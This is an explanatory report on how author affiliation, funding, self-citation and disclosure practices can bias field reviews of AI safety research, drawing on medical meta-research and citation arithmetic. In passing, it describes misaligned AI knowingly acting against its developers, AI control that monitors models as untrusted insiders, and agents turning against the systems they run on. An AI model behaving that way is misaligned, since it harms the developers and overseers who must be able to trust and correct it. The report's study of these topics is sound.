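# Author affiliation, self-citation and agenda promotion in reviews of AI safety research

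## Who writes reviews of AI safety research, and why it matters

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. University groups, non-profit organisations, government institutes and the companies that build the systems produce this research, and publish much of it outside journals, in preprints and on company web pages and internet forums. Very few people read more than a small part of it. The rest rely on field reviews, which are documents that describe or rank the research in all or a large part of AI safety for readers who will not read the research itself.

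Reviews of AI safety research predate the current generation of AI systems. In *AI safety*, a count of publications up to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) listed 45 surveys, eight on AI safety in general and the others on single topics such as fairness. They also noted that much interesting work never appeared in peer-reviewed outlets and that some of it existed only in blogs and their comments, which made researchers more likely to reinvent one another's ideas.

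Newcomers use field reviews to choose a topic and find people who work on it. Funders use them to decide what to fund, and sometimes commission them. Apollo Research, a non-profit, put together one of the reviews described below for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Governments use them too. The Australian Government's page *International AI safety report 2026* presents that report to the public as scientific information to support informed policymaking. Readers who know enough to notice that a review omits an important paper, or describes a rival method by its weakest version, hardly need the review. Other readers have to trust the authors, who usually work in the field themselves.

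### Five kinds of field review

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), publish accounts of their own approach to safety. In April 2025, thirty Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the dangers into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately instructs the system to cause. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and alignment research tries to make systems do what their developers intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee. Structural risks arise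 from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them, and structural risks because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply.

Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. One is better training, which depends on amplified oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. The other, which researchers often call AI control, is to monitor the model and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted insider, in case training has failed. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that engineers can add to today's training process at short notice over methods that promise stronger theoretical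 guarantees but may arrive too late. The plan is openly one company's, but they also hope it will help build a consensus on standards and best practices, and a newcomer could easily mistake its four areas and two lines of defence for an overview of the whole field.

Academic surveys usually start from a database search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the scholarly indexes Web of Science and Scopus, closing the search on 1 November 2023, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by tracing citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383 after two rounds of screening. The largest group of these deals with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause errors in a system's answers. Other groups deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool the system, or with ways for a system to learn by trial and error without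 doing damage.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this result to argue against treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They think this framing excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt the risk to resist safety measures. Their method favours this position to some degree, because a search for machine-learning papers with words that begin with "robust" will return a lot of work on noisy data. They also warn that they covered few preprints and no forum discussion, and work on existential risk is more common in both places than in journals.

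Some reviews are written by people who do not run the research they describe. One is the 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, the third in an annual series. The consultancy Arb Research went through a year of preprints, forum posts and social media up to 30 November 2025 and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. The compilers sorted these by research agenda, meaning a line of work with a shared aim or method, pursued in several papers and often by several organisations. They described each agenda in a sentence or two and listed its outputs. They call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the research and spent about two hours on each entry, which is enough to find an agenda's main papers but not to judge whether the papers are right. The review leaves out misuse and policy.

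The government-backed example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February 2026. It is the second in a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, advised by a panel nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, and makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. It states this change openly and refers to a United Nations panel that considers the broader concerns. Even so, a minister who reads only the 2026 edition gets a narrower picture of AI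 risk than one who read the 2025 edition.

Researchers also review their own agendas. Interpretability is the study of why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Today's systems are neural networks, which learn from data, and their developers design the training process but mostly do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out those mechanisms well enough to predict or change what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) describes the usual procedure as three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Single artificial neurons, the obvious choice of parts, work poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A well-known attempt to find better parts is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary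 network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal signals as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by more than two dozen people from companies, non-profits and universities, acknowledges that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations and that the field is still far from most of its goals. It considers which directions within mechanistic interpretability deserve priority, but not whether the same effort would do more good in another agenda. People who have built careers on mechanistic interpretability are not the obvious people to settle that second question, especially since a list of its open problems is also a list of projects to fund.

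These five documents are linked by shared authors and contributors, so they are not five independent opinions. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind co-wrote both the company's approach document and the interpretability review. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also co-wrote the interpretability review, and he and Kasirzadeh both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. The Shallow review thanks Casper, Nanda and four of Nanda's co-authors on the Google DeepMind document for their help. Such overlap is not improper in a small field, but it makes agreement between two reviews weaker evidence than it looks.

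### What medicine has measured

An author can have a stake in a review through a financial interest or an intellectual allegiance. A financial interest is money or business that the author, their employer or their funder could gain from the review's conclusions. An intellectual allegiance is a prior commitment to a theory or method, whether or not money is at stake. Medical researchers have measured what is associated with each.

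The starkest result on industry money comes from tobacco research. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 English-language review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on whether passive smoking harms health. Two trained assessors with no disclosed conflicts of interest rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what hypotheses Barnes and Bero were testing. The assessors and one of the two researchers also classified each article's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted review authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

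Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco affiliations wrote 29 of those. Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with tobacco ties (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is so wide that the exact multiple is very uncertain, but even its lower end is a large effect. Article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication made no significant difference. Ten of the 39 "not harmful" reviews came from authors with no known tobacco tie, so checking affiliations alone would have missed them.

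Tobacco is an extreme case of a pattern that is generally milder and less uniform. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting systematic reviews, evidence suggests that reviews with financial competing interests more often reach conclusions favourable to the treatment under study. But a pooled analysis of 1,110 studies in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that spin, wording that makes results look better than the data allow, was no more common in industry-sponsored work than elsewhere (risk ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34, where 1 means no difference). Perhaps money influences the choice of questions and comparisons more than the wording. Both findings are consistent with that explanation, but neither tests it.

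The evidence on allegiance comes mostly from psychotherapy, where researchers often run trials of a therapy they favour. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled thirty earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many trials, and corrected for trials that appeared in more than one. The mean correlation between researchers' allegiance and treatment outcomes was 0.262, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives the share of variation in outcomes associated with allegiance, about 7%. The correlation was similar across types of treatment, groups of patients and ways of measuring allegiance, but it varied with the meta-analysts' own allegiance to the hypothesis that allegiance biases research.

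A correlation like this could arise because researchers come to prefer therapies that work. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* They looked only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they assumed were equally effective. If allegiance merely follows efficacy, it should not predict outcomes in these comparisons. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, it explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, and they concluded that allegiance is a cause. The test depends heavily on the premise of equal efficacy, and co-author Bruce Wampold has long argued that established psychotherapies work about equally well. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* more cautiously distinguishes allegiance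 as a possible confound from allegiance as a proven cause.

There is some evidence on how a researcher's preference might affect a study's result. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, the link between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its outcome was stronger where the trials' methods were weaker. One possible explanation, given in *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, is that enthusiasm for one treatment leaves the other with less committed therapists or a poorer version of the therapy. Reviewers of AI safety research can similarly disadvantage a rival agenda by describing its least careful version.

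*Conflicts of interest and spin in reviews of psychological therapies* (Lieb, von der Osten-Sacken and colleagues, 2016) is a closer parallel to reviews of AI safety research than studies of clinical trials are, because it examined systematic reviews, published between 2010 and 2013. Reviewers frequently included their own primary studies, according to *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, and in 15 of 95 reviews they did not disclose their allegiance to a psychological therapy.

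### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Reviews of passive smoking addressed a question with a factual answer, whether it harms health. Field reviews in AI safety mostly describe and rank agendas, many of which aim at systems that nobody has built yet. Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which work on mitigations has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of the dangerous capabilities. Without an outcome to check a review against, it can be hard to tell whether the review is slanted or is correct but unpopular.

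It is also less obvious which conclusions a financial interest would favor in AI safety research. A tobacco company gained from the conclusion that its product was harmless, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers write at length that theirs could do severe harm. If a financial interest influences such a document, it would more plausibly affect which remedies are presented as sufficient, or which risks are treated as outside the developer's responsibility. Readers therefore cannot detect that influence just by looking for reassuring conclusions, as readers of the passive-smoking reviews could have done.

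The people who understand a method best are often its inventors, and some experiments require access to models that only a frontier lab has. Tom Everitt, who led the 2018 survey that Juric and colleagues singled out as the general survey of the field, is now a core contributor to Google DeepMind's document. He may well be among the people best qualified to write either. Heavy self-citation in a review can therefore reflect knowledge as easily as loyalty.

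The last obstacle is the small number of comparable reviews. Barnes and Bero had 106 reviews of a single question, enough for a regression, while AI safety has a handful of large field reviews a year, each with a different scope. Removing Google DeepMind's name from a description of its own plans also wouldn't blind an assessor to who wrote it. So neither the odds ratio of 88.4 nor the correlation of 0.262 can be used as an estimate for AI safety. The medical evidence is a reason to check reviews whose authors have a stake in them, but not to assume what the check will find.

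### What counts as bias

In this report, a review is biased if its citations or coverage differ from a stated baseline in ways that scope, quality or the authors' greater knowledge of their own work do not explain. A baseline is an outside measure, such as a count of papers or another review's bibliography.

Suppose that a lab's staff wrote 10% of the papers on a topic and that 40% of the references in the lab's own review of the topic are to those papers. Some of this gap of 30 percentage points may come from scope, if the review covers only methods for the lab's kind of model. Some may come from quality, if independent judges also rate the lab's papers above the rest. Some may come from knowledge, if the review cites an obscure in-house result that outsiders would have cited had they known of it. The rest is bias, which often can only be estimated as a range because each allowance involves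 judgement.

The baseline for judging a review's coverage needs as much scrutiny as the review. A review that gives a whole chapter to sparse autoencoders looks unusual compared with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers, since their search closed in November 2023 and left out most preprints. The same chapter looks ordinary compared with the Shallow review, where work of that kind has one of the longest lists of outputs. Both baselines reflect their authors' choices, so anyone who reports a departure has to name the baseline and say why it suits the review in question.

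The definition of bias does not depend on motive. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and practices, not as a deliberate attempt to skew results. Bias in a field review is a gap between the review and a baseline, and that gap can exist even if the people who wrote the review were completely sincere.

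## Identifying the authors' interests and judging what they disclose

Anyone checking a review for bias can start by finding out what its authors stand to gain from its conclusions and which ideas they are committed to. These interests show which departures from a baseline to look for, but not whether the review makes them. A reader can check how highly the review ranks security audits if its authors sell them, or how it treats competing methods if they invented one.

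### Making the list

For a first pass, a reader needs to know each author's current and former employers, their funders, whether they own shares in a company that the review could affect, and whether they helped found a research agenda that the review covers. The author list usually gives the current employer. The other facts come from CVs, the acknowledgements in earlier papers, company announcements and funders' public lists of grants.

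The reader then marks each fact as a financial interest, an intellectual allegiance or both. Non-profits can have financial interests too, because they depend on grants. The usual signs of allegiance are that the author invented a method, leads work on it or has defended it in print. A founder whose company sells a method he invented has both, and the list should show both because they can affect different parts of a review.

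More than 5,400 medical journals use a disclosure form that provides a ready-made list of financial ties. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reproduces two questions from it. The examples include ties that are easy to forget, such as expert testimony, lecture fees, patents, royalties and travel. Neither question concerns allegiance, so a reader has to add that to the list.

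Journals differ in how far back they ask authors to disclose interests. *Nature* asks about the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). Five years is a reasonable default for financial interests. A cutoff doesn't suit allegiance, since someone who founded an agenda ten years ago may be more attached to it now than at the start.

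### Four reviews compared

The table below covers Google DeepMind's account of its approach, the interpretability review, the 2025 Shallow review and a fourth review, *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026. In it, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank the work they think most urgent for protecting AI systems from theft and attack, for using AI in cyber defence and for containing AI agents that turn against the systems they run on. The last topic overlaps with AI control. The two main organisations behind the paper are RAND, a non-profit research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

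| Review | Employers | Who paid for or commissioned it | Financial interest | Intellectual allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Google DeepMind, for all 30 authors (one has since left) | Google DeepMind, as employer | The company gains if others accept its plan as a standard | Some authors research the methods in the plan, such as interpretability |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Nearly 20 organisations, including Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, start-ups and universities | Apollo Research wrote it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences | Grants for interpretability; sales, for the start-ups | Strong: most authors work on the agenda under review |
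| Shallow review | Arb Research | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Future commissions from the funder | Weak for the compilers; the funder has backed some of the agendas |
| Gekker and colleagues | RAND, Irregular and five others | The disclosure statement does not name a funder | Sales of security testing and of tools for monitoring AI agents | Not disclosed; one author helped to found AI control |

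The employer column shows almost everything a checker needs to know about the authors' interests in the Google DeepMind report. Twenty-nine authors list the company as their employer, and according to a note beside his name, the thirtieth, Vladimir Mikulik, did the work while he was there. An author list does not show who owns shares in the parent company, Alphabet, though large technology firms commonly pay staff partly in shares. Shah and colleagues also present the company's existing Frontier Safety Framework as the way it carries out its strategy against misuse. Readers persuaded by the report will probably think better of a policy the company already has, so a checker should look at how the report treats alternatives.

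People from Anthropic, universities and non-profits wrote the interpretability review, and most of them work on the same research agenda. The mix of employers dilutes the interest of any one company, but not the authors' shared allegiance to that agenda. Some of them helped to start parts of it. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research and Joshua Batson of Anthropic each co-wrote one of the early papers that applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Even so, their review is frank about the weak theoretical foundations of such methods, so strong allegiance doesn't prove that a verdict will be favourable. According to a note at the front, the review's perspectives need not be those of any single author or institution, but the note doesn't disclose anyone's interests.

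Non-specialists compiled the Shallow review, so they have less to defend, but their funder needs a closer look. Under its former name, Coefficient Giving made grants to Redwood Research, the non-profit that introduced the AI control agenda, and the review lists 22 outputs under control. At least some of the listed work therefore comes from an organisation the funder has supported. A philanthropic funder earns nothing when readers admire its grantees, so its stake is closer to an allegiance, a wish to see its earlier judgement confirmed. Arb Research's stake is financial, since it may want another commission. To check whether either stake affected the review, a reader could match the organisations in it against the funder's public list of grants, then see whether the review makes fewer criticisms of grantees' agendas than of the others.

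### How *AI Security Priorities* reached its ranking

The disclosure in *AI Security Priorities* is unusually complete, but it can be understood only alongside the method. Researchers from Irregular and RAND sent 30 interview invitations, held five interviews, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources to count the existing efforts on each one.

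Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a steeper scale, on which 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They then calculated a score for cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project itself, so a project with three existing efforts gets a quarter of the credit it would get with none. The team took the top ten projects by importance and the top ten by cost-effectiveness, merged those that overlapped, and ended with 18 priority areas. Experts on each area wrote a section about it, and Irregular and RAND researchers reviewed every section.

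### A disclosure that names the recommendations

The authors follow RAND's policy on conflicts of interest, and their statement does four things that disclosures often do not.

Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing, model evaluations and audits to frontier labs and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own equity in it.

They also connect that business to particular recommendations. The paper calls for public-private partnerships, wider security standards, protocols for auditing AI companies, and specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The authors write that all four match services Irregular sells and could enlarge its market, and that "Irregular may benefit financially from the adoption of this paper's recommendations." A second entry covers Everett Smith, who worked on the paper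 at RAND and is now co-founder and chief operating officer of Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors list the recommendations on agents that could help his company.

The statement also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interview questions and the workshop structure, and co-wrote or reviewed the sections. Readers who knew only that Irregular employed three of the authors might have assumed that the ranking came entirely from independent experts.

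The authors also report that RAND's peer reviewers had to declare their own ties and had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers received the full disclosure before reading the paper. RAND asked them whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the parties with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations and was proportionate to them.

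Readers can use the published scores to try the first of those questions themselves. Auditing protocols ranked second for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74, and red-teaming specifications ranked third, with 1.27. Irregular sells both services. Red-teaming ranked third with an importance score of only 18.0, against 46.9 for the project rated most important. Dividing 18.0 by 1.27 gives about 14 for the formula's denominator, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. The same calculation gives about 60 for security standards and about 226 for public-private partnerships.

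The high place of red-teaming therefore depends mainly on the judgement that it is easy or neglected. Part of that judgement came from the seven outside experts and the rest from two researchers who counted existing efforts, whose employers Gekker and colleagues do not give. If the true count were 28 instead of 14, red-teaming would fall from third to sixth. It would drop out of the top ten only if the count were more than two and a half times as large. Auditing would stay in the top ten despite any such error, because it also made the top ten for importance. A biased count could have raised red-teaming a few places, but only a large bias could have put it on the list.

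### What the statement leaves out

The statement covers only four of the paper's twelve authors. The other eight are Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, Vijay Bolina of Prometheus, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Lisa Einstein of the Hoover Institution and four RAND researchers. Palo Alto Networks is a large cybersecurity company, and new AI security standards could bring it customers. Gekker and colleagues report that they screened the section authors for conflicts. They may have found nothing worth reporting about these eight, but it would have helped readers if the statement had said so.

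The statement also does not connect Irregular with confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data and model weights secret even while a computer processes them. Confidential computing ranks fourth for importance, and the paper cites a 2025 document on applying it to AI systems, written by Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) and Anthropic. The statement's list of affected recommendations begins with "including", though, so it may not be complete.

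The disclosures omit allegiance because the authors set out to disclose only financial and institutional ties. Shlegeris co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced AI control. Two of the ten most important projects came to the workshop labelled "AI Control", one on permissions for AI agents (third) and one on provable limits to their actions (tenth). Nichols and Sella Nevo, one of the two senior authors, had already co-written a map of opportunities in the security of AI agents, which Schmidt Sciences published in 2025. These commitments may be why the team wanted these authors, but a reader would also want to know about them when judging why agents received their own theme.

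The lack of information about the people who did the scoring is a larger gap. Seven of the 14 workshop participants came from industry, and the workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The participants' ratings decided the importance ranking, yet readers cannot tell whether any participant worked for a company that sells audits or secure hardware. Anonymity may have made officials and company staff more candid. The team could have kept participants anonymous and still reported how many had a commercial interest in a project they rated.

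The statement has one plain error. It lists the recommendations that could help Watertight AI under Chapter 4, but they are in Chapter 5. Chapter 4 covers red-teaming and auditing, which are Irregular's concern. The statement also omits the reviewers' names and their answers to the two questions, so readers learn that RAND asked the right questions but not what it found out.

### Why a missing statement proves nothing

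Field reviews in AI safety often appear outside journals, where nobody requires a disclosure of interests, so many readers will find none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured how little readers can learn from a missing disclosure in the neighbouring field of social media research.

They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four sister journals, and kept 295 papers by 1,210 authors. They looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from them or written papers with their employees. They checked every employment and funding tie by hand against a second source. A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period.

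About 20% of the papers showed a tie in an affiliation, a competing-interests statement or the acknowledgements (95% credible interval 15% to 25%). The search found ties for 49% (43% to 55%). Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. In this literature, a declaration of no interests was only modest evidence that there were none.

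The true share of papers with industry ties is probably higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited papers in the sample, and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. Consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts usually don't appear in public records.

Other features of the study make the 49% less alarming than it sounds. The definition of a tie is broad, so a paper written four years earlier with one Microsoft employee could tie a paper about Facebook to industry. One tied author is enough to mark a paper with many authors, and only 21% of the authors had any tie. An author can also have a tie without it influencing the results. However, ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms themselves behave. Bak-Coleman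 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers who already had suitable ones. They have withheld their data because it would identify individuals, so nobody else can recheck the count.

The same checks apply to the critics. Their competing-interests statement includes small matters that many researchers would omit, such as Google's and Meta's payments for accommodation at two conferences and a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 in which Jevin West had a role but from which he received no money. They also report that the research centre to which West and Carl Bergstrom belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the study. They finish by denying specific kinds of tie, which readers can check much more easily than a general denial. The statement does not cover allegiance.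 Bak-Coleman had already led a paper in 2025 on the risks of industry influence in technology research, so he and his co-authors on that paper came to the data with a position to defend. That is a reason to read their definitions carefully, especially the broad definition of "tie", which such a position could have affected most.

The figures do not apply to AI safety, where many authors with industry ties work openly for the companies concerned. Former employment, shares and consulting are more likely than a current job to go unseen. A reader who finds no disclosure statement should list the authors' interests from public sources and treat any gaps as unknown.

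### Whether disclosure changes how people judge a paper

Gekker and colleagues justify showing reviewers the disclosure by saying that research demonstrates that knowing about conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". They cite no source for this, and the best direct test found no such effect.

John and colleagues ran that test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. The journal already collected authors' disclosures but did not show them to peer reviewers. For each manuscript, a computer randomly decided whether to email the disclosure to the first reviewer, then alternated for later reviewers, so the same paper usually had some reviewers who received the disclosure and some who did not. The reviewers did not know the authors' names, so they could not infer a conflict from an employer. They scored each manuscript on the journal's usual eight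 scales, the most important of which was overall desirability for publication, from 1 to 5.

Among the 888 manuscripts read by both kinds of reviewer, the average score was 2.74 from those who saw the disclosure and 2.70 from those who did not (difference 0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). For the 319 manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew of it gave slightly higher scores, 2.96 against 2.85 (difference 0.11, interval −0.05 to 0.26). Editors had earlier said that a difference would have to be at least 0.4 points to change their decisions, and the trial was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a difference of that size.

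In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who received a disclosure remembered it. Reviewers generally considered conflicts of interest important and believed they could correct for them. When asked what score they would have given under the other condition, they named almost exactly the score they had actually given.

The trial covered one medical journal, and John and colleagues did not analyse the text of the reviews, so they could have missed doubts that reviewers raised without lowering their scores. Only 115 papers had commercial funding, too few to give a precise result for that group. RAND's authors may have had in mind earlier studies in which clinicians rated invented abstracts and usually trusted them less when they disclosed a conflict of interest. But those clinicians knew they were taking part in a study, and many saw several abstracts in a row with different disclosures,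 which made the purpose easy to guess.

RAND also gave its reviewers more guidance than the trial did. They received two specific questions and a statement that pointed to specific recommendations. John and colleagues suggest that disclosure failed in the trial partly because nobody tells reviewers whether to reject the paper, look harder at the methods or consult someone else. RAND's procedure may well work better than forwarding a form, but the trial did not test it, so the claim that it sharpens scrutiny is unproven.

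Disclosure can also change what the conflicted person writes. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes experiments in which volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. The volunteers made too little allowance for these advisers' bias even when they knew about it, and the advisers could give more inflated advice when their conflict was disclosed than when it was secret. The researchers suggest that advisers felt they had given fair warning, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied these two mechanisms separately, and in an experiment with house prices, advisers again inflated their advice more when their conflicts were disclosed.

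Six experiments in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* found that disclosing an adviser's interest could also make people feel more pressure to follow the advice, even when they trusted it less, because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit that both knew about. Most readers of a field review never meet its authors and will feel little of this pressure, but a student who hopes for a job or a grant from one of them might feel more.

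Unlike the advisers in these experiments, review authors sign their work, expect criticism from colleagues, and will probably want to publish again, all of which should restrain them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and norms reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. That argument applies fairly well to AI safety, where a reviewer who favours his own agenda usually believes in it and so isn't lying to his readers.

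The list of interests is useful here too. Cain and Banker assess a disagreement in which Cain co-wrote the experiments on one side. George Loewenstein co-wrote all three studies of advisers and the trial at the *Annals*. Much of the case against relying on disclosure therefore comes from a few researchers with a known position. This concern applies least to the trial, because a computer assigned the reviewers, they did not know the trial's purpose when they scored the papers, and the main outcome was a score the journal already used.

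Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect that readers will correct for a conflict once they know of it. John and colleagues mention several other uses for disclosure: editors can send a conflicted paper for extra checks, outsiders can study how conflicts relate to conclusions, and authors who know they will have to declare a tie may avoid it or moderate their claims. For a field review, the most useful disclosure tells a sceptical reader which pages to check against an independent source.

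### A model disclosure

A disclosure of this kind can be short. It should connect each interest to the chapters it could affect, cover the method as well as the conclusions, treat allegiance as seriously as money, and end with a specific denial that someone could prove false. For an imaginary review with five authors, A to E, it might read:

> A and B work for a company that sells evaluations of AI models, and both own shares in it. The recommendations in Chapters 3 and 6 would increase demand for those evaluations. B also designed the scoring method in Chapter 3. C left a frontier lab in 2023 and still owns shares in it. The foundation that paid for this review has funded 14 of the 90 projects in it, and an asterisk marks each of the 14. C invented one of the five methods that Chapter 4 compares and has written eleven papers about it. D has argued in print that another of the five cannot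 work. E has published on none of the five. Two outside reviewers read this statement before they read the manuscript. The authors asked them whether the scoring in Chapter 3 favours evaluations and whether Chapter 4 treats the five methods by the same standard. Their full answers are in Appendix B. In the past five years, no author has had any other job, grant or paid work from an organisation whose research this review describes.

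## Counting self-citation against an outside baseline

A reader can use a list of the authors' interests to decide which names to look for in a review's bibliography, and can count those names in an afternoon from the reference list alone. But the count means little until the reader knows how often an impartial reviewer would have cited the same people.

### Three levels of self-citation

An author self-citation is a reference that shares at least one author with the review citing it. An organisational self-citation is a reference produced by the organisation that employs the review's authors. At the community level, a reader counts references by a wider group to which the authors belong, such as their recent co-authors or the other researchers supported by the same funder. Each measure is a share of the reference list:

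author share = references with at least one of the review's authors ÷ all references

organisational share = references produced by the authors' employer ÷ all references

community share = references with at least one member of the community ÷ all references

The author share of self-citations can be higher or lower than the organisational share. Shah and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the inner workings of language models that Neel Nanda co-wrote with researchers at Anthropic. Because Nanda is one of the report's thirty authors, this is an author self-citation but not an organisational one. They also cite the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which counts only as an organisational self-citation because none of the thirty is listed as an author.

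Coders need a rule for papers whose authors have different employers. Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published the work or employs more than half of its authors. The same rule works for a single employer, but the coder has to apply it to the work itself, wherever it was published. Their list contains DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model twice, once as a company report with an asterisk and once as a *Nature* article without one.

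The organisational share also becomes uninformative when a review's authors have many employers. The interpretability review had authors from nearly twenty organisations, and pooling them would count citations to much of the field as self-citations. Calculating a separate share for each employer is better.

To calculate the community share, the reader should settle the list of members before opening the bibliography. Otherwise the list may end up being the people the review cites, which guarantees a high share. The community share is the starting point for measuring insularity, a group's tendency to cite or work with its own members more than expected from its share of the literature.

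### Why the raw share misleads

A review with many authors will have a higher author share than a review with few, even if nobody favours anyone. Suppose that each author wrote a fraction p of the relevant literature, and that the authors published independently of one another. The chance that a randomly chosen paper is not by a given author is 1 − p. The chance that it is by none of k authors is (1 − p)^k, so the expected share is:

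expected author share = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, self-citations should make up about 5% of an impartial reference list for a team of five authors and about 26% for a team of thirty. A team of thirty with a self-citation share of 20% could therefore be citing itself less than chance would predict, while a team of five with the same share would be citing itself about four times as often as expected.

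Co-authorship lowers the expected share, because a paper by three members of the team counts as three authorships but only one entry in the list. If five authors had written all their papers together, their expected share would be 1% instead of 5%.

In the part of the Google DeepMind report's reference list counted below, the thirty authors' names appear 106 times, an average of 3.5 references each, or 0.53% of the list. If no two of them had written a paper together, those authorships would cover about 15% of the references. They cover 9.8% because many of the papers have several of the thirty as authors.

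The formula also requires a value for p, which depends on which works count as relevant literature. The same list includes Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* and a chess rating table. Because nobody at Google DeepMind wrote these, each one slightly lowers the self-citation share without making the treatment of safety research any fairer.

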